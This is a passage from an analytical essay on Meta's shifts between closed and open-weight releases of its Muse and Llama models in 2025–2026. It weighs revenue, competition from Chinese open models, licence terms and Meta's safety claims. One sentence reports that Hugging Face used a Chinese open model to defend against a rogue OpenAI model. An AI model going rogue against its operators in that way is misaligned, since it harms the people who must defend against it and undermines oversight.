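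The example may exaggerate the loss. When a customer leaves, Meta can use the processors for advertising and recommendations, which Zuckerberg considered more profitable than model sales in 2025. If that were still true, losing developers would cost Meta nothing while processors were scarce. The business case for closing therefore depends on Meta having spare processors or expecting model sales to become much more profitable.

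If Meta turned to closed models for business reasons, it must have been planning for future sales. Wang and his colleagues reportedly discussed a closed model in July 2025, a year before the paid interface opened, when Meta had hardly any sales of access to protect. A company planning to sell access would still have reason to stop giving its models away.

### How Chinese open models changed the sum

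By August 2026, Chinese startups led in open-weight models. Reuters, in *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026), judged that Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek's V4-Flash performed about as well as top American systems. Nathan Lambert, in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026), counted more than twenty Chinese open models better than any Western one, excluding Muse Spark Open and another American model released that week.

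The success of open models such as Kimi and Qwen reduces what Meta gains by publishing its own. Engineers who make those models run faster often improve software that runs many different models, and Meta can use that software while keeping its own weights private. If publishing saved Meta only an extra 2 per cent in the example, it would break even at sales of $0.8 billion instead of $4 billion.

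But Meta also has less to lose by releasing its models openly. A business that insists on running a model itself can download a Chinese one, so it would probably not have bought access to a closed Meta model. Some businesses have practical reasons to run models themselves. Reuters reports that Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to defend itself against a rogue OpenAI model because closed models restricted security work.

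If Meta releases no open models, it has no share of this part of the market. It may do well there when it does release them, because Lambert finds that developers adopt Western open models far more readily than Chinese ones of the same size and ability. Meta also wanted help from the US government, including looser limits on training data, and could argue for it more easily as the maker of an American alternative.

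Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* broadly suggests that in 2026 Meta first closed its models to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI, then changed course because running costs had surged and companies wanted control over the models they used.

Meta had probably already planned to return to open weights when it launched Muse Spark 1.2 as a closed model. It promised to open a version only five days later, and Patience thought the change looked like a reaction to something. But Meta had a 6,500-word essay ready, along with a new model that five hardware companies had helped optimise. Zuckerberg had also made the same argument in the Wall Street Journal the month before, according to Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’*.

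### Was openness a tactic for a company that was behind?

Nolan writes that Meta may have returned to open models to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. She also notes that Llama gave Meta influence over other developers, while its rivals collected more of the revenue. On this view, a company that cannot sell the best model gives away a slightly worse one, which pushes down its rivals' prices and earns it goodwill.

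The explanation that Meta released its models openly because it was behind fits the Llama years well, but not April 2026, when Meta closed Muse Spark while still behind. Muse Spark scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index at launch, according to *Life After Llama*, while the two leading models scored 57. Llama 4 had been further behind, and its failure pushed Meta towards closed models.

A narrower business explanation fits better. Meta seems to keep a model closed while it is good enough to sell and open it once a better one has replaced it. Unlike Llama 4, Muse Spark was close enough to the leading models to attract paying customers. By October, Lambert ranked Muse Wonder behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks. Meta kept Muse Wonder closed while opening the older Muse Spark 1.2.

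### Taking the safety caution at face value

Osmani was more sympathetic in *Notes on Meta's Muse Spark 1.1*, calling the closed release "a defensible call under real constraints, not an abandonment of principle". He counted competition and regulation among those constraints, along with safety. He hoped Meta would publish a slightly weaker open model alongside its closed flagship, which it did three months later.

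Meta's test results give this view some support, because a company interested only in revenue would not have needed to publish the high rating for biology. The board's promised role in approving release criteria also supports it. The strongest objection is that Meta's leaders were considering a closed model before they could have had any such results.

Others doubted Meta's account of itself altogether. *The Future is for Everyone Meta* called Zuckerberg's August essay "a capital expenditure plan in search of a philosophy". Meta's spending makes that suspicion understandable, but Zuckerberg had been making the argument about concentrated power since at least 2024, when Meta was spending less than a third as much, so he did not invent it to justify the larger budget.

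### Was the 2024 condition too vague to matter?

Patel had wanted a written rule instead, and the Center for AI Policy later found the word "uniquely" in Meta's first framework unclear. If a safety promise is vague enough, a company can decide for business reasons and cite the promise whenever it supports the same choice.

Nobody outside Meta could enforce the promise, which is a good reason not to rely on it. But that does not prove the promise had no effect, since people inside Meta may have taken it seriously. Meta's 2026 rules on retraining also made the condition less vague. A company that wanted only an excuse could have written looser rules, though Meta can change these whenever it likes.

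### Why open a large model in October 2026?

If revenue were Meta's only concern, it might have been expected to keep Muse Spark 1.2 closed, because releasing it openly let outside firms sell the same model. *Muse Spark Open API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a comparison from the tracking site ModelIndex.ai, lists five hosts the day after the release, all charging $1.25 and $4.25 per million word fragments.

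Those are the prices Meta charges for Muse Spark 1.3, a newer and better model. A developer who only wants to rent a model so has little reason to leave Meta for an older version at the same price, though hosts could cut their prices later. If a tenth of customers left, instead of half as in the worked example, Meta would gain from publishing as long as its sales were below $20 billion.

The licence also protects Meta by requiring large hosts to make a separate agreement. Lambert says other prominent developers of open models use similar terms to collect a share of what hosts earn. If hosts in the original example paid Meta a fifth of their sales, the break-even point would rise from $4 billion to about $6.7 billion. It is unclear how large a host must be to need an agreement, since Riley puts the threshold at $20 million of revenue over twelve months and Lambert at $20 million a month, but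 the biggest cloud companies exceed both.

Lambert thinks such complicated terms are an unnecessary risk for a company trying to win developers back. Meta accepted that risk, which suggests it cared about the hosting revenue. But it did not protect its sales by publishing a severely weakened model. Lambert estimates that the extra safety training lowered Muse Spark 1.2's score on the Artificial Analysis index by only about one point, and the licence lets companies use the model internally.

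So the October release is compatible with a business motive if Meta was weighing the revenue it would actually lose, not trying to keep every possible sale. In that case, Meta should be willing to open Muse Spark 1.3 once most of its paying customers have moved to Muse Wonder. If it refused then, with little money at stake, that would be better evidence of a safety concern than keeping Wonder closed is now.
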